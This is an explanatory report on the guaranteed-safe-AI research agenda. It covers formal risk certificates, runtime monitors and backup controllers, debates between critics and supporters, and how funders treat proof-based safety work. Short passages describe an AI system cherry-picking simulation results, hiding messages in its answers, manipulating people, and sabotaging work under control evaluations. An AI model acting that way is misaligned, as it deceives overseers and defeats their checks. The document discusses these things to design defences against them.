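A checker can confirm the bound by testing the condition at nine levels and looking up the values of V at levels 0, 3 and 10. It does not have to simulate anything, and the bound holds however long the run lasts. Finding V is the hard part, but an AI system can guess and have the checker test each guess.

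### When the model is wrong

Suppose the modellers made a mistake and the true probability of an upward step is 0.4. The chance of reaching level 10 is then about 4.2%, more than five times the certified limit. The proof contains no error, but it assumes an upward probability of 1/3. At the true probability, the expected value of V after one step is (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1/2) × V(x) = 1.1 × V(x), a 10% rise, so V is no longer a certificate. The checker could not have discovered the mistake, because the modellers gave it the wrong number.

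If the modellers had known that they were unsure, they could have asked for a certificate that covers every upward probability up to 0.4. V(x) = 1.5^(x−10) is one. For an upward probability *p*, the expected value after one step is:

(1.5*p* + (1 − *p*)/1.5) × V(x)

The factor in front of V(x) rises in a straight line from 2/3 when *p* is 0 to exactly 1 when *p* is 0.4, so it never exceeds 1 in that range and the checker has to test only the two ends. Convex sets of probabilities are convenient for the same reason. The probability may change from step to step, or depend on an opponent who watches the machine, as long as it stays at or below 0.4. The new bound is V(3) = 1.5⁻⁷, or about 5.9%.

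| | Upward probability 1/3 | Upward probability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of reaching level 10 | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Limit from V(x) = 2^(x−10) | 0.8% | None |
| Limit from V(x) = 1.5^(x−10) | 5.9% | 5.9% |

Making the certificate robust loosens its limit. If the upward probability really is 1/3, the robust certificate overstates the danger more than eightfold, and an operator who insists on a limit of 1% has to reject a machine that meets it. Most of the increase is unavoidable, because no valid limit for the whole range can be below 4.2%. To get a lower one, the operator has to learn more about the machine. The other 1.7 percentage points come from the simple form of the certificate, and more effort in the search can remove them by finding the more complicated function (1.5^x − 1)/(1.5¹⁰ − 1).

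### Certificates for more realistic systems

Researchers used arguments of this kind long before ARIA existed. *Ranking and Repulsing Supermartingales for Reachability in Probabilistic Programs* (Takisaka, Oyabu et al., 2018) collected versions from formal verification, control theory and other fields, and added two new ones.

Dalrymple's examples of useful certificates included reach-avoid supermartingales, which show that a system will probably reach a target without entering an unsafe region. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) gives the conditions for such a certificate, a function V of the system's state. V must be at most 1 at the start and at least some number λ in the unsafe region, and its expected value must fall by a fixed amount at each step until the system reaches the target. The chance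 of failure is then at most 1/λ. Dividing the first certificate for the risk level by its starting value puts it in a similar form, with λ = 128, but it is only a barrier certificate because its expected value stays constant instead of falling.

Žikelić and colleagues also tightened the bound by using the minimum number of steps a system needs to reach an unsafe state. With an upward probability of 1/3, the expected value of 1.5^(x−10) falls by one eighteenth at each step, and the machine needs at least seven steps to climb from 3 to 10. Their argument therefore allows the limit to be multiplied by (17/18)⁷, which lowers it from 5.9% to 3.9%. In their own example, the tighter bound let them prove 99.9% reliability with λ at about 100, while the older bound needed 1,000.

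For most systems with a neural controller, researchers train a second neural network to serve as V. The conditions have to hold at every state, not just at sampled ones, so a verifier divides the possible states into small boxes and calculates a range that is certain to contain the network's output for each box. If the condition holds across the whole range, it holds throughout the box. Otherwise, the verifier can split the box and try again. The number of boxes grows rapidly with the number of variables, which is largely why the method had worked mainly on small problems.

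In an experiment by Žikelić and colleagues, a simulated agent had to cross a square of nine rooms, from one corner to the opposite one, without touching the walls, while random noise disturbed every move. A controller trained for the whole journey sometimes hit a wall, and the software could prove nothing about it. The researchers then broke the journey into shorter trips between rooms, with up to four hours of computing for each. This produced a three-stage route with guaranteed success rates of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, or about 33% for the whole route. The true success rate was probably much higher, since none of the runs they plotted along this route touched a wall. But the guarantee is far weaker than Dalrymple's specification, which allows a failure rate of 0.01%, even though the problem has only two variables.

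### Monitors and backup controllers

A proof completed before deployment must cover every situation the controller might meet. Dalrymple also considered checking each action just before the controller takes it, which can be much easier because only the current situation matters. He took the idea from the Simplex architecture, an established design in control engineering. As *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes it, a monitor watches for imminent danger, a backup controller can always supply a safe command, and a switch decides which controller's command reaches the machine. The main controller can then be arbitrarily complex and needs no proof of its own.

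Some engineers put most of the verification into the backup controller and the switch. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can remove the need to verify the backup beforehand. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls equipment.) In one case study, neural networks flying groups of F-16 aircraft occasionally issued unsafe commands, but there was still a proof that no collisions would occur.

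Their method, which Dalrymple cited, allows an action only if the backup could still bring the machine to safety after it. Suppose the backup can always lower the risk level from 7 or below but may fail from 8. At level 6 the main controller may act, because the level can rise only to 7. At level 7 its next action might raise the level to 8, so the switch hands control to the backup. The switch also hands over control if the check fails or takes too long, relying on the previous step's proof that the backup could bring the machine to safety. The machine starts in a recoverable state and every permitted action leaves it in one, so by induction it never reaches level 8.

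This argument relies on the world model being accurate. If the level can sometimes jump by two, an action at level 6 can take the machine to 8, and neither the check nor the backup will prevent it. Dalrymple therefore wanted another monitor to test whether incoming data fit the model, and especially the assumptions of the safety proof. He also wanted the backup to have stronger guarantees than the main controller, in a wider range of situations, even if it did the job less well.

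Such a monitor would immediately detect a jump of two levels, which is impossible under the model. A wrong probability takes longer to detect. If the true chance of an upward step is 0.4 and the model uses 1/3, it would take about 200 steps for the difference to reach the usual threshold for significance, with 80 upward steps against an expected 67. Runs from level 3 last about 13 steps on average, so 200 steps is about 15 runs. Each run has a 4.2% risk of reaching level 10, so the chance that at least one has already done so is about 47%. A monitor is therefore a poor substitute for a robust certificate when the error is small and steady.

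### What existed in 2024

The pieces were at very different stages when ARIA launched the programme.

| Step | Available in 2024 | Still a hope |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Separate languages for many kinds of system; research tools for extracting data from papers and spreadsheets | One language for all of them, with AI assistants fluent in it |
| Specification | Formal ways to state limits on probabilities | A usable definition of harm, and an accepted process for agreeing on limits |
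| Controller | Small neural networks trained together with a certificate | A controller for a large real system that outperforms existing ones and has a proof |
| Proof search | Algorithms that find certificates for systems with a few variables | Frontier AI that finds them for something like a grid |
| Checker | Reliable checkers for mathematical and logical proofs | One checker for many kinds of certificate about physical systems |
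| Monitor and backup | Working methods for robots and aircraft | Checks that run fast enough with a large world model |

*Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (December 2024) presented the first method for building neural supermartingales for systems that change continuously, and demonstrated it on a pendulum that a controller has to keep upright despite random disturbances. Like the nine rooms, the pendulum is a standard small test problem. The programme's main technical bet was that such methods could be scaled up to a national grid.

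The weakest step was having AI systems search for proofs of this kind. In his August 2024 revision, Dalrymple described its feasibility as "uncertain" and added a fallback. Instead of a proof, an AI system could supply the complete record of a randomised calculation whose method is known to give the right answer eventually, or to come close with high probability. For the risk level, the calculation might be 10,000 simulated runs. About 68 would reach level 10, which puts the risk at roughly 0.7%, give or take 0.2 percentage points.

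A dishonest system could repeat the simulation many times and submit only the luckiest result. The checker would therefore confirm that the random numbers came from a public source that nobody controls, and that every step of the record follows from them. This is much easier than finding a proof, but it shows only that somebody ran a sound statistical test honestly. The answer can still be wrong by chance, and such a simulation can easily miss failures as rare as the 1 in 10,000 that Dalrymple's specification allows. He hoped to reduce that problem by having an AI system search for the worst case among the unknown choices.

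## The machine-learning sceptics' case and the replies

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) answers the agenda's critics point by point. She considered two critiques the most substantive. One was Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), which argued that proofs were very unlikely to protect anyone from the main dangers of AI in the near term. The other was *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing tool used by about a million developers. Hatfield-Dodds had attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and he turned down an offer to co-author it.

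### A proof covers the model and not the world

Dickson uses the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, to show how little a formal guarantee about software covers. The engineers had a guarantee that bugs in the onboard software would not make the rover fail, but they had no proof about the landing itself, or even that a short circuit would not stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

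He uses self-driving cars to test whether anyone can do better. Lives depend on these cars, companies have invested heavily in them, and their developers use formal methods. Yet no car comes with a proof that it will not crash, because its models only roughly approximate the road.

Dickson thinks the gap is much wider for biological threats. Predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating a body of some 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022 a leading research group simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. The prediction would also require measurements to start from, and a multi-year project at Google had mapped only about a millionth of one human brain.

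Hatfield-Dodds also argued that a world model moves the problem without solving it, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would prefer researchers to list the threats that worry them and ask directly why each one would or would not happen.

Ammann replied that a model can be true without being exact. A prediction that a machine's temperature will stay below 50 degrees is right whether the temperature is 20 degrees or 49. Applying this to viruses, she said a modeller could compare every protein that a virus makes with every protein on the surface of human cells and check whether any pair would let the virus in, without simulating a body. If none would, the virus cannot infect anyone. Because the test is cautious, it would also block some useful gene therapies.

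This answers the demand for whole-body simulation well, but it leaves out a danger that Dickson had already mentioned. Somebody could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into human cells, and a test for infection would miss it. Omohundro proposed something more modest in a reply to Hatfield-Dodds in the comments under Ammann's essay. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that a DNA synthesiser makes nothing else. Biologists would still be responsible for the list, so this does move the problem, but to a document that experts can read and correct.

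Hatfield-Dodds was not persuaded, and called it "risible" to claim that anyone could build such cautious models without making them vacuous. A model in which anything can happen is always true, but no controller can be proved safe in it. He also thought that monitoring a system in operation would be pointless if its guarantee were real, but this argument is weak because the monitor is there to catch errors in the model. The real disagreement is over his first argument, because a model has to allow enough possibilities to be true while ruling out enough to prove a useful controller safe, as the two certificates for the risk level showed. Whether that is possible probably depends on the system.

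Part of the quarrel arose because Dickson misread supporters as promising a failure rate of zero. In a comment on his essay, Agustín Martínez Suñé pointed out that a specification can allow some probability of harm. Dickson had also written that rough estimates of failure rates would be a much more reasonable goal. The weakest guarantee that Ammann accepts is not far from such an estimate. It comes from a calculation that is certain to be right only if it runs for ever. Dickson and Ammann could agree to use such a method and still disagree about calling it a guarantee.

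Dickson also asked how a buyer could know that the machine she receives is the one in the proof, with no defective parts or secret backdoors. The user of an online chatbot cannot inspect anything. Ammann would use cryptography to tie each certificate to a particular system, but accepted that people would then have to trust the hardware. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats formal verification as one kind of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. It assesses the quality of that evidence partly by how well the verified model matches the finished system.

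### Harm as a formula

Even with a perfect model of the world, somebody has to define what must not happen in it. Dickson's example is a chatbot that should never help spread misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context, so truth is not the right test. The developer also cannot know whether a reply will end up in a private email or a political speech, so does not know whose beliefs to model.

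In a comment on Goldhaber and Omohundro's list of possible projects in *Provably Safe AI* (2024), Hatfield-Dodds asked supporters to write a world model and a safety specification for a biology laboratory. Together, these had to block dangerous outcomes without blocking the work of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who studies biosecurity. The techniques for preventing a pandemic overlap with those for causing one, so a specification that mentions only the techniques will permit too much or forbid too much.

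Dalrymple and colleagues had conceded in 2024 that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general. They suggested defining harm separately for each context, or using several specifications at once in case one was inadequate. Ammann developed the first suggestion, arguing that a specification need not describe human values if it can identify which states of a particular system are unacceptable. If the system has a backup controller, the specification need only cover whether the backup could still rescue the system.

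She added that other methods have the same problem, but it is harder to see. In Constitutional AI, for example, developers train a model to follow a written list of principles, and it is unclear how the list affects the model's behaviour. Outsiders can at least read a formal specification and object to it. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) makes a similar case for formal methods in general, in which a human checks the short, readable statement of a claim and a machine checks the long proof.

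That division of labour works only if the requirement can be stated briefly. For a program that sorts a list, the requirement is that the output contains the same items as the input, in order. Nobody has offered a comparable statement for misinformation, and Ammann agreed that natural language is too open-ended for the approach. She does not think it is a promising way to build safe chatbots.

This concession matters because the AI systems Ammann hopes to contain include some that could exploit human psychology. Another commenter, who had studied how to generate programs from specifications, asked how anyone would specify that an AI must not do this. Ammann's essay contains a partial answer. People could give the AI only tasks with a single correct solution, and require a proof that there is no other. The AI could then only supply the solution or decline, a choice that conveys one bit of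 information and leaves very little room for a hidden message. The commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work consists of such tasks, but nobody in the discussion gave a figure.

Hatfield-Dodds was frustrated that supporters talk about closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but about the need for rigorous guarantees on current or near-future AI when they argue for the agenda's importance. Ammann's defence is that narrow applications can add up, because a rogue AI or a terrorist would have much less to attack if engineers secured power grids, water supplies and most software. Hatfield-Dodds agreed that better software security would be valuable, but did not think it was really an AI safety agenda.

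The supporters have the stronger argument when equipment has agreed physical limits, such as the maximum load on a power line. The objection holds for open-ended behaviour, as Ammann largely accepts, so developers still need other methods for general-purpose assistants.

### Networks too large to verify

Hatfield-Dodds said that even a very small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. He also would not accept a proof that ignored rounding, because numerical bugs occur in practice.

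Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security and writes a newsletter about them, came to the same conclusion in *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025). He now calls verifying neural networks themselves a "nonstarter". He regards *Compact Proofs*, a 2024 study by Gross and colleagues, as the last serious chance to verify them in time to matter, and as roughly a negative result. On a toy problem in a toy network, the work needed for a proof grew almost as fast as the cube of the network's width. At that rate, a network a hundred times as wide would need up to a million times as much work.

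Supporters mostly agree with the sceptics about the size of the networks, but say they don't need to verify the networks. If a large model plans deliveries for a fleet of lorries, for example, a small program can check the plan for overloaded lorries and excessive driving hours without examining the model. Omohundro wanted a gatekeeper of this kind between every complex AI system and the world. Tegmark (2025), in a talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, again proposed replacing neural networks with verified programs that the networks had written.

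The critics were right about large networks, and this damages the 2024 plan more than Ammann acknowledged. She wrote that the objection was not central because the agenda does not seek guarantees about large AI models. But Dalrymple had planned to verify a compressed frontier model and put it in control. Unless that network was very small, his plan faced the difficulty that Hatfield-Dodds described.

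Checking outputs avoids that difficulty but relies more on the world model. The lorry plan is easy to check because the program only has to add up weights and driving hours, but to check a command to a power grid, it has to predict what the grid will do next.

### The price of proof

Dickson argued that if it were remotely practical to prove that a drone could never hurt anyone, companies would already be selling such proofs, because they would be worth a great deal of money with or without advanced AI. He also doubted that leading AI companies would let outsiders inspect their hardware and source code, which he thought would be necessary for anyone to trust a proof about a deployed system.

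Hatfield-Dodds did not expect explicit, verified software to beat machine learning at the things machine learning does best, so he thought somebody would go on selling the unverified version. He also did not think developers could avoid this problem by building AI as a tool that only answers questions, because a user can turn the tool into an agent by writing a short loop that requests the best next action, carries it out and repeats.

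Goldhaber and Omohundro instead attribute the lack of examples to a shortage of programmers with the mathematical skill to prove programs correct, and they expected AI to supply that skill. Dickson agreed that AI would help to find proofs but doubted that it would help much with models, at least until it was far more capable than human experts, which would be too late. He argued that experts had already spent millions of hours on modelling and that more workers at the same level would not transform it. This seems too pessimistic for work that divides easily into parts, where a thousand times as many experts would make a large difference. His argument is more convincing where the obstacle is a lack of measurements.

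Dalrymple responded by choosing markets where unverified products do not sell. He wrote that a system's safety is irrelevant unless people will accept the system as a substitute for less safe alternatives. He therefore looked for applications where unreliability was already keeping AI out and where automated control could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. He also required an existing controller as a baseline for measuring improvement.

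Some companies already use proofs to check their software. Amazon's cloud business verifies Cedar, its language for specifying who can access what, in the proof language Lean, according to *Asking the Right Question*. An error in such a language could expose many customers at once, and the language is small and exactly defined. Neither is true of general-purpose assistants, which people buy without any proof. Goldhaber and Omohundro's plan for wider adoption depends partly on a destructive AI-powered cyberattack, which they thought would change what the public demanded. They wanted to have designs ready when it came.

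### What Dalrymple promised the sceptics

Dalrymple had foreseen much of this. His thesis named a sceptical claim for each technical area to challenge and described the demonstration that would do so.

| Technical area (2024 numbering) | The sceptic's claim | The evidence promised |
|---|---|---|
| TA1, tools | Nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world | A tool with which experts who are not mathematicians can write models and specifications of their own systems, and connect them across fields |
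| TA2, machine learning | Even with a specification, training an AI system that provably meets it would not be economically competitive | A trained controller for an important complex system, in simulation, with verified limits on risk and better performance and resilience than uncertified ones |
| TA3, applications | Even if such systems existed, the economy would adopt only mainstream AI | An organisation that keeps one in real, everyday use |

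These correspond roughly to the objections about harm, networks and cost. The demonstrations would have answered some of those objections better than others. A tool that engineers enjoy using shows that they can write specifications, but not that the specifications capture what matters. The trained controller would have been stronger evidence, but ARIA later cancelled the work meant to produce it.

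To deal with the objection that a proof covers only the model, Dalrymple relied on human audits, monitoring and his choice of applications. No technical area had the task of refuting it. He wanted systems that scientists already understood and could measure, and that would stay predictable after small disturbances. Success in a simulation could not have settled the matter, because the simulation could contain the same mistake as the proof, and only a system in everyday use would have tested the model against the world.

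### Telling progress from elaboration

Hatfield-Dodds also found detailed papers unconvincing as evidence and would have loved to see a demonstration project. Replying to Ammann in early 2025, he called the agenda "vaporware", a word for products that companies announce but never deliver, and quoted the Royal Society's motto, *nullius in verba* ("take nobody's word for it").

The complaint applies especially to the theory teams, because nobody can try out their definitions on a current model. If a theorist publishes a more general definition of a world model, an outsider cannot easily tell whether it brings a safe power grid any closer or only makes the theory more elaborate.

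One supporter replied that it was too early to judge, since *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* was less than a year old and nobody had promised major projects for 2024. Several researchers wanted to clarify the concepts first. Early theory also lacks benchmarks because a benchmark needs an agreed task and a way of scoring it, and a new theory is often an attempt to define the task. Alan Turing defined computation in 1936, before there were electronic computers to test the idea on. His example shows only that a theory can succeed without benchmarks, and many theories without them have led nowhere.

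Goldhaber and Omohundro advised against building much with the tools of 2024. They wrote that a team might spend a year on a verified controller for an industrial process, when an AI system might generate one in an afternoon two years later. That may be good economics, but a lack of results looks the same whether researchers are waiting for better tools or their idea has failed.

Dalrymple's test for theory was how much the funded researchers built on one another's work, along with some subjective review. This would show whether the teams were cooperating but not whether their work was useful, because a closed group can cite and extend its own definitions indefinitely. The software developers were to meet requirements set by the theorists, and users within the programme were to review the interface. Only the applications faced an outside comparison, because they had to outperform existing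 controllers.

Even without a benchmark, theorists can offer better evidence than this by publishing a precise question before they work on it. Dalrymple did this when he asked whether a modelling language could stop the order of unrelated events from affecting the result. An outsider who cannot judge the question's importance can still find out whether somebody has answered it.

They can also report the size of the problems they solve. Dalrymple wanted application areas with problems in five sizes, from almost trivial, through sizes that existing methods handle routinely, to one that would be "a game-changer". Sceptics could track a team's progress if it published the largest size it could handle each year, with the computing time and assumptions required. Failures can also be informative: *Compact Proofs* quantified how quickly the computation its proofs required grew, and Dougherty abandoned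 a line of research on the basis of that figure.

The most concrete test so far is a bet about a project on Goldhaber and Omohundro's list, a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody could pick it. Hatfield-Dodds said that either nobody would attempt the project or the attempt would fail, and offered odds of up to ten to one. A co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* staked $1,000 against his $10,000.

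Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if there is no verified design or if fewer than three working copies exist. Otherwise, experts get the design in advance and have until the end of 2027 to pick the lock. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, so that a useless but technically unpickable lock does not count. At these odds, ignoring draws, the supporter needs only about a 9% chance of winning to break even, so taking the bet did not show that he or she expected success.

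A lock contains no AI, but the first two objections apply to it on a small scale. Its designers have to model real metal and define "picking" broadly enough to cover tricks nobody has thought of yet. Losing the bet would not show that the agenda is hopeless, since perhaps nobody will have tried to build such a lock. But a sceptic would find it hard to dismiss a lock that survived a year of expert attacks.

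These exchanges favour Dalrymple's explanation of the neglect, disbelief, over low legibility. The critics who wrote at length mainly doubted that the approach could work, and Hatfield-Dodds asked for a working object rather than a better benchmark score. But people who gave up on the papers because they could not follow them are unlikely to have written detailed replies, so their reasons would not appear in this record.

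### Who rejects what

None of these critics rejects formal methods altogether. As an example of outright rejection, Omohundro cited a 1979 article in which three leading computer scientists argued against formal verification. He blamed the article for setting the subject back by decades. Hatfield-Dodds opened his talk by saying that he quite liked formal verification. He supports research on the agenda as one part of a varied portfolio, but rejects the claim that it can guarantee safety. Dickson expects formal methods to make cars and drones safer and to keep bugs out of the software that runs power plants, but he wants people to look elsewhere for solutions to the most serious threats from AI.

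Dougherty's position lies between theirs and Omohundro's. He wants proofs for the software everyone depends on and for a gatekeeper-like interface between an AI system and the world, but he rejects formal specifications of human values. He treats formal verification as one layer of defence among several, because a proof leaves a gap between the specification and the world, and an attacker may also get in through a side channel, such as the time a computer takes to answer. Omohundro told him that he would rather try to close the gap than fully accept this layered approach.

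The programme moved towards the uses its critics accept when it turned to cybersecurity in 2026. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA gives the rapid advance of frontier AI as the reason.

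## What other funders of AI safety research ask for

Some researchers may have ignored proof-based safety because nobody would pay them to work on it. If most funders prefer work that mainstream machine-learning researchers can judge, an early-career researcher has good reason to run experiments on current models, whatever she thinks of proofs. Funders' preferences are easier to investigate than researchers' private opinions, because funders publish what applicants must show.

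The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds university research, ran the *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* call (2023) with two philanthropic organisations, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, published a *Request for Proposals* (2025) covering technical AI safety. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with other governments, companies and charities. In early 2026 DARPA, the American defence agency behind the ARPA model, sought proposals for CLARA, a programme that combines machine learning with logical reasoning.

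| Call | Sum | Who judges | What applicants must show | Theory or proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, 2023 | $20m over two years; up to $1.5m a project | NSF officers, on the advice of outside experts | A precise safety property, the assumptions behind it and a plan to validate it | Proof optional |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | About $40m; typically $50,000 to $5m a grant | Its own staff | Usually, a project that meets the criteria for one of 21 research areas | Theory invited in a few areas |
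| Alignment Project, 2025 | £27m; usually up to £1m a project | AISI researchers, then an independent panel and a selection board | Relevance, feasibility, innovation, usable results and a capable team | Invited on equal terms |
| CLARA, 2026 | Up to $2m an award | A separate team tests the funded work | Software that proves its answers and makes no more errors than the best existing systems | Proof required |

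None of the four excludes proof. Open Philanthropy's criteria fit the claim about funders best, and DARPA's contradict it.

### Open Philanthropy's preference for experiments

Open Philanthropy starred its eight favourite research areas, and seven of them centre on experiments with language models. One is the control evaluation, in which one team makes an AI model try to sabotage its work without getting caught, while another team tries to get useful work out of the model anyway. A reviewer can judge a new defence by how often the sabotage succeeds, without adopting a particular theory of why a model might attempt it.

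In its guide to the 21 areas, Open Philanthropy (2025) writes that, wherever possible, thorough experiments on today's models are more sensible than "doing math or theorizing". It did invite theoretical work on how neural networks learn, but it required theorists to check that real networks don't commonly violate their claims. It also asked them to start with toy models and move to language models as early as possible.

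ARIA's theory teams would have struggled to meet that condition, because defining a modelling language involves no claim about neural networks. Their work would probably have fitted best under "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence", which was for entirely new approaches. Applicants there needed a strong record in a difficult field and a case that the central problems were tractable, with some chance of real-world feedback. Open Philanthropy warned that it would set a high bar, both because the area had not made clear progress and because "we may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals".

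That admission is better evidence for the legibility explanation than anything in the critics' essays. Open Philanthropy wrote that it might not be able to tell good work from bad, and it steered applicants who had a choice towards other areas. It also described its whole list as biased towards areas its evaluators knew. But the remark about progress shows that disbelief played a part too, and an applicant who was turned down might not have known which reason applied.

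Other funders had already limited AI safety grants to particular methods or topics. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) records $16.6m that Open Philanthropy recommended for alignment research that, as the title states, works with deep learning systems. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, reports that the fund gave more than $5m to 11 groups after calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content.

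Even so, Open Philanthropy accepted much of the argument for proof. It agreed that experiments alone cannot answer questions about every possible input, and expected theory to matter more as models became more capable and less trustworthy. It also pointed out that people trust nuclear power plants and rockets because of validated theories rather than trial and error, much like Dalrymple's comparison with bridges.

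One of Open Philanthropy's starred research areas, which it particularly recommended to theorists, deals with failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a billion, a test of 10,000 random prompts has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including such a case. Researchers in this area try to estimate the failure rate from the network's internal activity instead. Open Philanthropy preferred that they start with failures common enough to measure by brute-force sampling, so that anyone could check the estimates against the true rate. This gives theorists something like a benchmark, but the estimates apply to a specified mix of prompts and don't set a limit that holds for every prompt.

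### What NSF meant by evidence

Open Philanthropy also helped fund a call for proposals that NSF published in February 2023, a year before Dalrymple's thesis. The call asked for close counterparts to all three parts of guaranteed safe AI. Applicants had to define a safety property precisely, identify the assumptions about the environment under which it held, and offer at least partly automated or interactive methods for determining how far a system satisfied it. They could support their claims "empirically and/or with mathematical proof".

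NSF was much less hopeful than Dalrymple about the "for all" condition. It thought verifying guarantees for every possible input might be impossible, and expected researchers to rely often on data generated systematically from realistic but pessimistic conditions. Testing with such data is more demanding than using a fixed set of test prompts, but still leaves cases untried. NSF also ruled out research on defending learning systems against adversaries, although the clever adversary had been Tegmark and Omohundro's main reason for insisting on proof.

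NSF required every project to include a component that learns from data. Each project also needed a plan to validate its methods through simulation, prototypes and work with an actual learning system, which could be small, so theory alone did not qualify. NSF returned applications for more than $800,000 without review if they did not include an experiment on such a system.

The choice of reviewers may have helped theorists more than the wording of the call did. NSF usually sends a proposal to three to ten outside experts in the fields it covers, so specialists in formal verification could assess a proposal about verification. A proposal that machine-learning researchers find hard to understand is at less of a disadvantage when they are not the only reviewers. Open Philanthropy could observe the process and see anonymous reviews, but NSF made the decisions.

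NSF announced $10.9m in its first round, which ExecutiveGov reports went to 11 projects. The projects include work on reinforcement learning guided by a specification. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* describes a project on whether autonomous machines in unfamiliar surroundings will avoid hazards such as collisions with cyclists and pedestrians. These topics are close to the control problems in Dalrymple's plan, but NSF, unlike Dalrymple, did not ask anyone to start by unifying the languages people use to describe the world.

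### Proof as a requirement at DARPA

Grosof (2026), who manages CLARA, writes in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* that machine learning is widely applicable but hard to verify, while automated reasoning, in which software applies logical rules, is easy to verify but narrow. He wants systems that combine the two and can prove each answer they give.

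Grosof gives the example of a pilot project he had worked on, which checked compliance with a US banking regulation. The software applied written rules to a case and showed the chain of rules behind its answer, so a compliance officer could inspect each step without knowing formal logic. Grosof reports that it was about a thousand times faster than the existing, mostly manual process and raised about a hundredth as many false alarms.

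A proof of this kind shows only that a single answer follows from the rules and facts supplied. One of Grosof's military examples is a rule against choosing a target too close to a school bus. If a neural network mistakes the bus for a lorry, the software can still give a valid proof that the rule permits the strike. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee in advance about a whole family of situations. That guarantee would have had to include some limit on how often the network makes that mistake. Grosof also wants safeguards inside the models, whereas a gatekeeper checks them from outside.

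Both programmes use methods that are hard to scale to large systems. Suppose a system has to reason about 600 true-or-false statements. A complete table of their joint probabilities has 2⁶⁰⁰ entries, more than 10¹⁸⁰. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, the system needs only 60 × 2¹⁰ = 61,440 numbers. Grosof hopes to use this kind of structure to make computing time grow polynomially rather than exponentially with the amount of knowledge. Like Dalrymple's proofs about connected components, this reduction depends on an assumption, in this case that the groups are independent. If a storm can damage power lines in several groups at once, the groups are dependent and the smaller tables give wrong answers.

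DARPA judges the teams it funds by measures familiar to machine-learning researchers. Grosof requires full verifiability in both phases of the work, with an error rate no higher than the best existing system's. The combined system must also make more reliable decisions than a conventionally built one and, in the second phase, learn a new task from less data. Independent testers will set problems at hackathons and record whether the tools work together, mostly as pass or fail.

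CLARA's teams must produce proofs, and outsiders can still compare their software with its rivals, so the programme combines two things that the argument about legibility tends to separate. Work that can't yet be compared with anything is harder to fund, whether or not it involves proof. It is too early to know whether anyone can meet CLARA's targets, because DARPA (2026) planned to start on 22 June 2026 and the first phase lasts 15 months.

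The awards are modest. The official notice, reproduced in SamSearch's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (2026), limits each to $2m over both phases. Besides CLARA, DARPA funded formally verified drone software in the 2010s, and its AI Quantified programme seeks mathematical guarantees about what AI systems can do.

### The Alignment Project's open door

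AISI is the closest comparison to ARIA because both are British public bodies that address advanced AI. When a prospective applicant asked whether AISI preferred theoretical or empirical studies, it replied, "No preference; both are viable" (*The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025). AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* has 11 areas, including cryptography, computational complexity, game theory, and guarantees in reinforcement learning. AISI says it deliberately chose areas that the AI safety community underrates.

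UK AISI quotes two of the project's advisers who go further, Shafi Goldwasser, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Andrea Lincoln, of Boston University. They support approaches that seek "provable guarantees of alignment". Both argue that such approaches are needed because AI safety measures will have to withstand pressure, whether from an attacker or from the AI's own optimisation.

ARIA is one of the project's backers, so this openness is not entirely independent of it. The terms were also less favourable to theory than the reply suggests. UK AISI recommended projects of four to six months and considered longer ones case by case. A team can prove a theorem in that time, but it would struggle to design a language for world models and wait for others to build on it. Research papers did count as finished work, so theorists did not have to deliver software.

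UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with an average grant of about £450,000. The funded projects include theoretical work. For example, Ben Van Roy's department, Stanford MS&E, says he will develop a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system.

UK AISI chose three projects to illustrate the range, and the closest to ARIA's plan is from LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded. One component of LawZero's system proposes hypotheses and another checks them, much as a gatekeeper separates searching for a proof from checking it. But LawZero's checker is a trained model, and the two components communicate in ordinary language, so passing its check is weaker evidence than a certificate that a small program can confirm.

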